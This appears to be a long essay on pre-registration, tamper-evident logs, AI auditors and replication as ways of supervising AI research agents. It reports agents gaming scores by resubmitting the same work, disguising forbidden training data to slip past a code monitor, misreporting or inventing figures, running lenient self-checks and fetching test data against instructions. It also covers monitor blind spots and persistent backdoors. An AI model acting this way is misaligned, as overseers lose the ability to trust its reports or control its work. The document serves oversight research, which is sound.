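Chen and colleagues had their agents write something like a registration for every attempt. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one alignment failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

Before training, the agent wrote the short paper mentioned earlier, which had no results section. It covered the reasons for the method, at least five related papers, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then froze the paper and later posted the same text with the score, so the agent couldn't revise its reasons to fit the result. The monitoring model checked the paper against the code and also rejected any paper that left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run. Approval applied only to the exact code it had checked, and the scoring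 program would not score anything unapproved.

Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would get (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. This discouraged agents from neglecting any one benchmark. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

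| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a text | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
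| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% |

The frozen papers fixed less than a full pre-registration would. The published example, on sycophancy, says the training is expected to carry over to new questions, but not by how much or what result would count as failure. The papers prevent an agent from inventing its reasons afterwards, but they don't correct for picking the best of many attempts. They also record what each of the 1,601 methods was supposed to do, including the ones that didn't work.

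The study also shows that a standard can be fixed in advance and still be too weak. The system rejected any method that left the trained model's 95% interval entirely below the untrained model's on one of three tests of general ability. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, that rule can miss a loss of 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes a collapse in general abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

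A stricter plan would state the largest acceptable loss, say three points, and reject a method unless the confidence interval for its loss excluded anything larger. This would probably require well over a thousand questions per test, which is a good reason to use it only on the winning methods.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

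This is impressive, but the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could adjust theirs over roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the promising ones. The human and agent ideas were sometimes similar. Against deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

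In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, produced an alignment score of 65% on the auditing tool Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. But the agent was trying to raise this same score, so the 65% is the best of many scores and needs a fresh test.

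### Letting fixed rules decide what to report

In these examples, people or agents still decide what to conclude from a result. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), which governs AI agents that analyse brain scans, gives that decision to a program.

The agent first turns a question into a plan with a fixed format. One plan states that people with dementia have a smaller hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, than healthy people. It names one dataset for the main analysis and another for the replication, and lists what the analysis will adjust for, such as age, head size and scanner. CONFIRM hashes and locks the plan before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and puts the result through five checks:

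| What could be wrong | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| The agent tried many tests and reported the best | The result stays significant after correction for every test tried |
| The groups differ in where or how they were scanned | The analysis includes every measured site, scanner or software difference between the groups |
| The sample is too small | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
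| The result depends on arbitrary choices | At least 60% of alternative analyses agree |
| The result doesn't recur | The effect has the same direction and is significant in every replication dataset |

For a claim about a single brain measure, the correction in the first check is:

required *p*-value = 0.05 ÷ (largest of: tests declared, tests in the agent's history, tests run)

If the plan declares one test but the history contains 40, the result needs a *p*-value of 0.00125 or less. The agent writes the summary but can't overrule the checks, and a program removes any number in the summary that doesn't match the results.

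Users choose one of three standards before seeing results. Screen applies only the checks for multiple tests and for scanning differences, Replicate adds the replication check, and Full applies all five checks.

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark of 489 claims. They designed 150 to be flawed, for instance by drawing patients and healthy people mostly from different scanning sites. For 70 others, AI models and human experts judged whether published studies supported the claim. Most of the rest had no clear answer in the literature and didn't count towards the scores.

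The table below shows the share of claims that each method accepted from three groups: the 150 flawed claims, 31 claims that the literature supports and 15 that it doesn't. All the claims from the literature here concern a single brain measure.

| Method | Flawed claims accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from an earlier system, VERITAS | 38% | 65% | 40% |
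| Single AI judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significance test alone | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three AI critics, from the system NeuroClaw | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen standard | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate standard | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full standard | 0% | 48% | 13% |

The 61% is Screen's result, but Screen also accepted 40% of the unsupported claims. Full accepted none of the flawed claims, but it only matched the panel of AI critics on the published findings. Almost all of CONFIRM's advantage comes from catching one flaw, mismatched scanning sites. The other methods accepted 79% to 100% of the claims with that flaw, and Full would have accepted 24% of all the flawed claims without its check for scanning differences.

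The comparison favored CONFIRM because Wei and colleagues designed the flawed claims to break its rules. But the AI judges accepted the claims even though they had received evidence that site and diagnosis went together. Unlike a program, which applies its rule every time, an agent can fail to use the information it has about a problem.

Better evidence comes from 289 plans that an agent both wrote and ran. Full confirmed 74 of them. Wei and colleagues then tested as many of the plans as they could on new data. Of the confirmed findings, 63% replicated, compared with 15% of those Full withheld. Only 25% of the confirmed findings passed all five checks again, mainly because many of the new samples were too small.

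### True findings that strict rules withhold

The larger set has 51 claims that published studies support, including patterns across the whole brain, and Full withheld 30 of them. About 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in the second dataset. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects don't hold in these data, which is plausible in a field where small studies often exaggerate effects. But some real effects may not have shown up in the second dataset. Full withheld 30 true findings if the literature is right about all 51 claims, but only about four if every claim that failed to replicate is false.

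Correcting for every test also makes real improvements harder to detect. Suppose an improvement is large enough that one test at the 5% level would detect it 80% of the time. If the agent has run 150 tests and divides the threshold by 150, it will detect the improvement in the same data only about 21% of the time. Choosing the most promising method and registering one test of it on new data brings the chance back to 80%, but requires collecting that data.

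How strict the standard should be depends on how the company will use the result. If it only wants ideas for further experiments, a false one wastes a few runs, and Screen would be strict enough. If it wants to tell customers that the chatbot is safe, it should use a stricter standard and accept losing some true findings. It has to choose before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to pick whichever standard the result meets.

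A withheld claim can also pass later if the agent revises its analysis plan. In one case, the agent claimed that healthy people's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, are larger at older ages. CONFIRM withheld the claim because different versions of the software had processed the scans, and the version was related to age. The agent added the software version to the analysis, and the revised claim passed on new data. CONFIRM allows such revisions but counts every attempt against the agent, and it rejects revisions that change the question. Starting from the 150 flawed claims, an agent ran 10,716 revisions, and none passed.

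### People at four points, and a record of failed predictions

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTitan*, used pre-registration in a project where AI agents did much of the daily work. They tested whether a type of language model improves if it runs some of its layers twice. Earlier studies had reported gains, but the models they compared also differed in shape. *LoopTitan* compared a model that repeated layers with one of the same depth that didn't, and found that the repetition itself contributed almost nothing.

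The researchers kept four decisions for themselves, though they could delegate them:

- whether to start a study, or change what an approved study compares
- whether to accept a change to the code
- whether to allow runs that would exceed the study's budget of processor time
- whether to conclude a study

Between these points, the agents wrote and reviewed code and ran experiments. A program checked every run against the registered plan, using the settings the run had recorded, not the agent's report. Agents could repeat a run if the infrastructure failed, but not because its result looked wrong. The public record covers 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 that failed or were stopped.

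Eleven of the twelve studies registered predictions. One of them made five predictions about residual scaling, a setting that reduces how much certain layers contribute. The setting has the same effect as a combination of changes in training, including a lower learning rate and smaller starting values for those layers. AdamW and Muon are two algorithms for training a model, and the figures are changes in the model's error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

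| Registered prediction | Result with one seed | With all available seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Under AdamW, scaling lowers the error by more than 2 | 4.0 lower: held | 1.4 lower |
| Scaling gives the largest gain of four steps under AdamW, and at least 3 less under Muon | Second largest, and 3.01 less: held in part | 2.7 less |
| Under AdamW, the learning-rate part alone lowers the error by at least 2 and stays within 2 of full scaling | 2.9 lower, and 1.2 from full scaling: held | 0.8 lower |
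| Under AdamW, the starting-value part alone changes the error by no more than 2 | 2.3 lower: failed | 0.3 lower |
| Under Muon, neither part alone changes the error by more than 2 | 1.0 higher and 0.9 lower: held | 1.4 higher and 0.4 lower |

Under the registered rules, three predictions held, one held in part and one failed. The last column shows that with more seeds, the first and third predictions would have missed their thresholds and the failed one would have held.

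The problem was in the plan, where Tian and colleagues had based the threshold of 2 on how much results varied between seeds in an earlier version of their code. They later found that two single runs under AdamW could easily differ by 3.7 by chance. They kept the registered verdicts on record but used the new noise estimates for the paper's conclusions. So a supervisor who reads that a prediction "held as registered" still needs to check how many runs the plan required.

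Somebody also has to compare the final report with the plan. Fujimura required agents to keep append-only records, meaning they could add entries but weren't allowed to change or remove any. The agents had to save each plan before running its experiments, and label each claim in the finished paper as exploratory or not. Across five papers, they labelled 54 of 83 claims exploratory.

One agent studied whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands that have similar water conditions. It planned to repeat the analysis with shuffled data, and wrote a rule for qualifying its claim if the shuffled data did equally well. The shuffled data did do equally well, but the agent's draft reported the improvement without applying the rule. A reviewing agent, built on another company's model and with access to the records, noticed the omission. The final paper says that the study did not establish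 any improvement from the satellite data. The saved rule made the reviewer's case much stronger, but it affected the paper only because a reviewer noticed that it hadn't been applied.

### Weak theories, rigid workflows and secret trials

Szollosi and colleagues rightly object that pre-registration doesn't repair a weak theory. Suppose the company had registered its first test of the arithmetic problems while the scoring script still counted "Sydney and not Canberra" as a right answer. The result would have met the standard without any change of plan, and the claim would still have been false. A registered study can also confirm a prediction that every rival explanation shares.

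This is a good reason not to treat registration as a mark of quality, but a weaker reason not to register, because a written plan gives a critic something to examine before the experiment runs. She can ask whether the measure captures what the company cares about and which result would count against the theory. If the agent can't name such a result, it probably isn't ready for a confirmatory test.

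Another objection is that making agents plan everything in advance seems likely to hurt their performance. Anthropic found that its agents did much worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow.

But the company can fix the claim without fixing the workflow. It can specify the question, the final test and the standard of success, and leave the agent free to decide what to read, what to try and when to give up on an idea. Chen and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Their agents had to freeze a description of each method, but could choose almost any method and change direction after every score, and they still made progress on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues report removing only the shared forum, the literature review and internet access from the harness, so it isn't clear how much the papers themselves slowed the agents down.

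The most awkward objection to pre-registration in AI research is that an agent can run a cheap trial, see the result and then register a "prediction". Vaccaro quotes a related argument from the economist John Horton and colleagues that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from trying every version. To prevent secret trials, the template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs, but an agent or a person could fail to do so.

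The supervisor can do better by preventing the agent from running the final test before it registers a method. Suppose the agent secretly tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing. The agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then register it. If the registered test uses the same questions and seeds, the method is certain to pass again. If the supervisor draws new questions and seeds after registration, the method has only a 5% chance of passing. The agent can still run as many trials as it likes on the old questions, because they only help it decide what to register.

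This doesn't work when nobody can get fresh data, as with a historical dataset that the agent has already downloaded. The supervisor then needs a complete record, kept by something other than the agent, of what the agent ran before it registered the plan.

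## What experiment logs reveal and what they miss

To find out what an agent tried before it registered a plan, a supervisor has to look in the experiment log. If the log covers only the winning run, she can't learn from it that the winner was the best of 150. A useful log includes the failed and abandoned runs, in enough detail for someone else to check them:

| What the log keeps | What the supervisor can check with it |
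|---|---|
| Every run, including crashes | How many attempts the best score came from |
| The exact version of the code | Whether the agent ran the method it described |
| Seeds, settings and data | Whether someone else gets the same result |
| Raw outputs, such as the chatbot's replies | Whether the scoring script worked |
| Scores, with the time of each | Whether a prediction came before the result |
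| The agent's messages and written reasoning | What the agent was trying to do |

The supervisor had to read the raw outputs to discover that the script was counting "Sydney and not Canberra" as a right answer. People are tempted to delete these outputs because they take up the most space.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can remove the runs that make its best result look lucky. It might also do this by accident, for instance by deleting failed runs to free up disk space. So a separate program should write the log, and the agent's account should be able to read it but not change it. Chen and colleagues protected their held-out data in a similar way, keeping it under a separate user account and using the operating system to stop the agents' account from reading it.

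The company can also use hashes to make tampering visible. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, followed by entry *n*)

If someone removes run 40, the hash stored with run 41 no longer matches any entry in the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly post the latest hash somewhere it can't backdate, as it did with the registered plan.

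Even a log that nobody can alter misses whatever the agent does outside the logged system. The computing bill provides a rough check. If the log contains 150 runs of forty minutes each, they should have used about 100 processor-hours. If the bill is for 130, somebody has to find out what used the other 30.

The agent's own summary can't replace a record made by the system. Trehan and Chopra had their coding agent write up its work at the end of each session, which helped it keep track of a long project. But such notes contain only what the agent noticed and thought worth writing down.

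*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose report contradicted its own saved results. The agent, running GPT-5 mini, pruned a small neural network (removed some of its connections) and reported that the network's energy use had fallen to about 596 picojoules. The saved results gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before pruning. No code had produced the lower figure. The agent had halved the saved figure while writing the report because it assumed that hardware would skip the missing connections.

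A supervisor can also read too much into a system's record. An entry marked "completed" means only that the program ran to the end. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that a script can finish without an error and report plausible scores even when the agent has departed from the planned experiment.

### Two AI scientists and an invented task

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs help an auditor. The study first looked for faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from a hypothesis to a finished paper.

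Language models may have seen the answers to any published task, so Luo and colleagues invented a new one. Each item is a row of symbols, each with a shape and a colour. A hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI scientist has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

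Luo and colleagues suspected four faults, one of which was choosing easy tests. They offered each system 20 datasets under random names, together with the best known score on each, and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it picked any. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its selections, compared with 18% when it wasn't shown the best known scores.

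The researchers also checked whether the systems trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that used the test data properly could score only about 80% or 70%, and anything much higher would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data in any of 40 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, after using part of the data or generating its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and mentioned neither in its papers. Some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also didn't disclose its substitutions.

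To test whether AI systems choose metrics that flatter their results, Luo and colleagues gave two systems a pair of equally reasonable metrics. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They added errors that lowered one score more than the other. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 systematically reported the more flattering metric, but their choices were rather arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when they listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

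The last suspected fault was using test scores to choose which experiment to report, which inflates the result. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from 0% before. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

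Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it. Some faults were too rare to provide enough examples, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The auditor judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code together:

| Suspected fault | Right with the paper alone | Right with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
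|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Training on the test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Given the papers, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. It did much better with the logs and code, but not well enough for anyone to act on its verdicts alone. If its errors on the four checks were independent, a project with no faults would pass all four only 23% of the time (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73). A supervisor could use the auditor's flags to decide what to read, but she would be wrong to reject every flagged project.

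### Newer agents, newer auditors

Those systems and their auditor are old by the standards of late 2026. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer agents on 15 open problems, nearly all set by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent had to write a paper and hand over its code and logs. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

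An AI judge ruled that 114 of the 135 submissions broke at least one of these rules. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a training log for each seed. Honest reporting seems to be improving in the best models. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, but six of the nine agents never passed it.

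Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' full records and found that in 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of method at two settings each, but left four of those runs out of its schedule. It then built its completion check from the same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. Even if a log of those 41 runs were accurate, a supervisor would have to compare it with the original plan to notice the four missing runs.

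When agents report contradictory numbers, they usually seem to have mixed up real results rather than invented them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the log for a number is a poor check because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

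Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It then repeats the comparison with false values close to the real one. If 0.4573 fits the context as well as the reported 0.4583, the match may be a coincidence. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so failing this check isn't evidence of misconduct.

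The total of 114 failures also depends on the judge. The official judge ran on GPT-6 Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions under the same rules, it passed twice as many of them as the official judge had.

Auditing is easier if the agent's system links each claim to its evidence from the start, as *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested a research system that files every query, result and version of the code in order. They took 50 claims from its report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol to find them. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of its accusations that are right with the share of errors it finds:

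F1 = 2 × errors found ÷ (claims flagged + errors present)

The auditor scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. It would have scored 0.67 by flagging all 50 claims, so it must have missed most of the errors when it didn't have the records.

The same auditor did worse with the less orderly records of two other research agents. In one case, a report had dropped a warning about reusing its validation data. A reader could have found the omission from the log, but the evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three audits of the report's claim missed it.

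Queen and colleagues developed DiscoveryAgent, so they had an interest in its success. They planted errors only in the reports and left the logs accurate, which makes the task easier than it would be with incomplete logs. Their smaller experiment with people suggests that handing over the code isn't enough. Four reviewers who had an hour with a paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, while four who also had the records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of the auditor.

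The records also helped Queen and colleagues fix a fault. An auditor traced some suspicious predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded from the internet against instructions. Because the system had saved its state after every round, the researchers could return to the end of round five, tighten the controls and continue from there.

AI agents don't always misreport their experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which reviewers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agent also supplied a single script to reproduce all its results.

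### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied the logs of its own automated research. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A program scored every submission on a held-out test and posted the score on a leaderboard that all the agents could see.

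In one run, agents had to teach a model groups of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing members of a group. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone well. The logs showed bad behavior that the researcher had missed, though it didn't ruin the run. One agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another stopped using the public test and tried to raise the held-out score directly. A third decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping that one would score well by chance.

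In the best run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive further training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The agents reached the top score almost at once, so the metric could no longer measure progress. They then invented harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors that ordinary further training doesn't remove. They did much the same when the team repeated the run. The team believes the agents did better research because they were no longer chasing a score. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, which may just have been easier to make progress on.

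In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were taking over the AI safety community, and other language models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so they kept resubmitting it until they got a high score. The researchers asked them to try new ideas, changed the scoring and even supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The researchers acknowledge that assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

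The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to read as a run went on. Late in the backdoor run, one submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2", which somebody who had followed every step might understand, but a supervisor opening the log at that point would not. Chen and colleagues had less trouble with unclear descriptions because their agents had to write a self-contained paper for every method.

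The Arcadia team copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and questioned the copy to find out what the agent was trying to do. They asked what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the answers and the agent's behaviour matched what the researchers really wanted. Because the team questions a copy, they don't disturb the original agent, and they can also question copies made from old logs.

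The answers were often surprisingly frank. The agent with the nearly identical submissions explained that it was treating them as independent draws because only its best score would count. But an agent can lie, as the team points out, and even an honest answer may be a guess at what the questioner wants to hear. The question about competition practically suggests that competition is the problem. The ten nearly identical submissions are much better evidence than the agent's explanation. Questioning is most useful for finding the parts of a long log that somebody should read.

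### Thirty-nine detected cases

Chen and colleagues searched for cheating on a larger scale. Their August study produced 1,601 methods, and after each run a monitor checked the full record of how the agents had developed each method, including their written reasoning. These records were too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor split them into chunks. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each chunk from 1 (entirely legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat that the agent had carried out). The monitor flagged a method if any chunk was rated 4 or 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the whole record to confirm the flag.

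The scan found 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score from noise. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the code monitor, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the study reported none of them as a best method.

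That is reassuring about the main results, but 39 includes only the cases the monitor detected. If the monitor catches a share *d* of all cheating and makes no false accusations, the real number is 39 ÷ *d*. That would be about 49 if it catches 80% and 195 if it catches 20%. Chen and colleagues don't estimate *d*, but they say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might.

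A supervisor could estimate what the monitor had missed by having people read a random sample of the other 1,562 records. Even if they read 100 and found no cheating, the true rate among the rest could be as high as 3%, or about 46 more cases.

She could also estimate the total number of cases with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a second, independent reader finds 30 cases, and 20 of them are among the monitor's 39. The monitor has caught two-thirds of what the second reader found. If it caught the same share of all cases, the total is 39 ÷ ⅔, or about 59. This estimate is too low if the monitor and the second reader tend to overlook the same kinds of cheating, which is likely if they run on similar models.

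### Where a complete log still fails the reader

The most obvious problem with logs is their volume. At ten minutes per submission, a person would need 33 hours to review the 200 submissions from a 16-hour run. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that checking a research agent's claim should take far less effort than producing it. Raw logs often fail this test. The paper describes evaluators who spent hours tracing what an earlier AI scientist had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research.

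People also tend to find what they expect. The Arcadia researcher who thought the first run had gone well missed the gaming. A researcher made the opposite mistake with a repeat of the blog-post run, dismissing all of it even though one agent had restarted with a fresh memory, stopped resubmitting drafts and begun collecting real data, at least until it lost first place. The team suspects that a researcher with a firm impression of a run will ask an AI system to look for evidence that supports it. A supervisor can guard against this by writing her questions before she sees the scores and by asking for the best evidence for and against her view.

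AI models can read all of the logs, but they may share the agent's blind spots. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating. If that model doesn't recognise some shortcut as cheating, the agent could take the shortcut and both checks could miss it. Giving the log to another company's model may help, though different models can also make the same mistakes.

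The agent's written reasoning is the easiest part of a log to search for intentions. For example, a plan to disguise forbidden training data may be obvious there even if the code shows no sign of it. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Supervisors will probably have to rely more on code, outputs and submissions, and they should be cautious about treating harmless-looking reasoning as evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

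### The failures that papers leave out

A good log shows a supervisor the approaches that didn't work, which people seldom publish. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians who worked with GPT-5 Pro and found it too confident in existing methods. The mathematicians weren't surprised, because explanations of why an obvious strategy fails are "largely absent" from the mathematical literature that such models learn from.

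An automatic log records the failures with almost no extra work. With a record of all 150 attempts, the supervisor can work out how much of the best result's lead is likely to be luck, which she could hardly do for a human paper that reports one success. She can also see whether a method performed badly or its training run crashed.

The failures can help the agents too. When Chen and colleagues let their agents read one another's results, the best method against sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run of the search, so this is only weak evidence. In the chatbot example, an agent that learns from the log that longer training made no difference can spend its next forty minutes on something else.

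## Replication by independent agents

A complete log shows how an agent reached a result, but not whether anyone else would reach the same one. To find that out, somebody has to replicate the result by making a new attempt to obtain it. Agents have made this cheap. In one recent test, an attempt cost about $12, so a company could order a hundred for about $1,200. But a hundred agents can agree and all be wrong. How strongly their agreement supports the result depends on what each attempt changes and on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

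### Four ways to check a result

A new agent could check the claim that arithmetic problems make the chatbot stand by its right answers in any of these ways:

| Check | What the new agent does | Errors it can expose | A false result that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the original code with the same data and seeds | Missing files, invented numbers | The script counts "Sydney and not Canberra" as right, and does so again |
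| Rebuild | Writes new code from a description of the method | Bugs in the code, steps the description leaves out | The description calls for a user who is always wrong, so a chatbot that never changes its answer gets a high score |
| Reanalyse | Analyses the saved replies in other reasonable ways | Results that depend on one arbitrary choice | The method was lucky with these 1,000 questions, so every sensible analysis finds a gain |
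| Repeat | Uses new questions or a new model | Luck with the old questions, gains peculiar to one model | The user is always wrong in the new questions too |

A more demanding check doesn't necessarily include the easier ones, since an agent can repeat a study on new questions and still use the old scoring script. What a failure means also depends on the check. A failed rerun means something is wrong with the code or the records, but if a repeat on a new model fails, the original claim may still hold for the old model, or the new attempt may have been clumsy, as Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 may have been.

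### Rebuilding published results

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce social science results. It used 48 economics and political science papers whose code human reviewers had already rerun successfully. Each agent received the data, a description of the methods and the results tables with every number blanked out, and had to write its own code to fill in the tables.

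The best agent, running GPT-5.4, got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the estimates it produced. The weakest agent was right for 75%, and guessing that every effect was positive would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, the usual margin for a 95% interval.

Another agent then compared the mismatched numbers with the original code to find the causes. It attributed the largest share of mismatches to papers that left out or misdescribed something the code did. For example, one paper left out which number in its data stood for the Democratic Party, and an agent guessed wrong. Earlier reruns hadn't exposed these gaps because a rerun never uses the written description. The attributions are rough, since human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they examined.

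Machine-learning papers may be harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The more the papers' authors had released, the better the agents did:

| What the authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
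| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 5 judged the 400 attempts from their logs and outputs and confirmed 73 as successful, while the agents had claimed 128 successes. One agent claimed 43, of which at most 10 were real. The strongest agent claimed 19, but the judge confirmed 27. An agent's own verdict on a replication therefore needs checking like any other result.

These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. The agents also gave up early in failed attempts, after using an average of 29% of their computing budget. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the published number. Nobody can say whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the mismatch, because no human had reproduced the results on the same machines.

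If an agent of this kind reproduces a result, that is strong evidence for the result, but a failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence against it. Suppose 80% of results are true, and the agent reproduces 41% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A success raises the probability that a result is true from 80% to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 71%. These figures hold only if the replication could have exposed the error in a false result.

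### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred checks

Two checks are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Copies of one model aren't independent because they learned from the same data in the same way. If one copy misreads an ambiguous instruction, the others probably will too. Random variation makes the copies phrase things differently and sometimes try different methods, but it doesn't give them different knowledge.

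*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared error in models' rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around a wrong value, so averaging many of them removes the scatter but leaves the shared error. Switching to another model gave only limited help, because the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on how the study treated extreme values.

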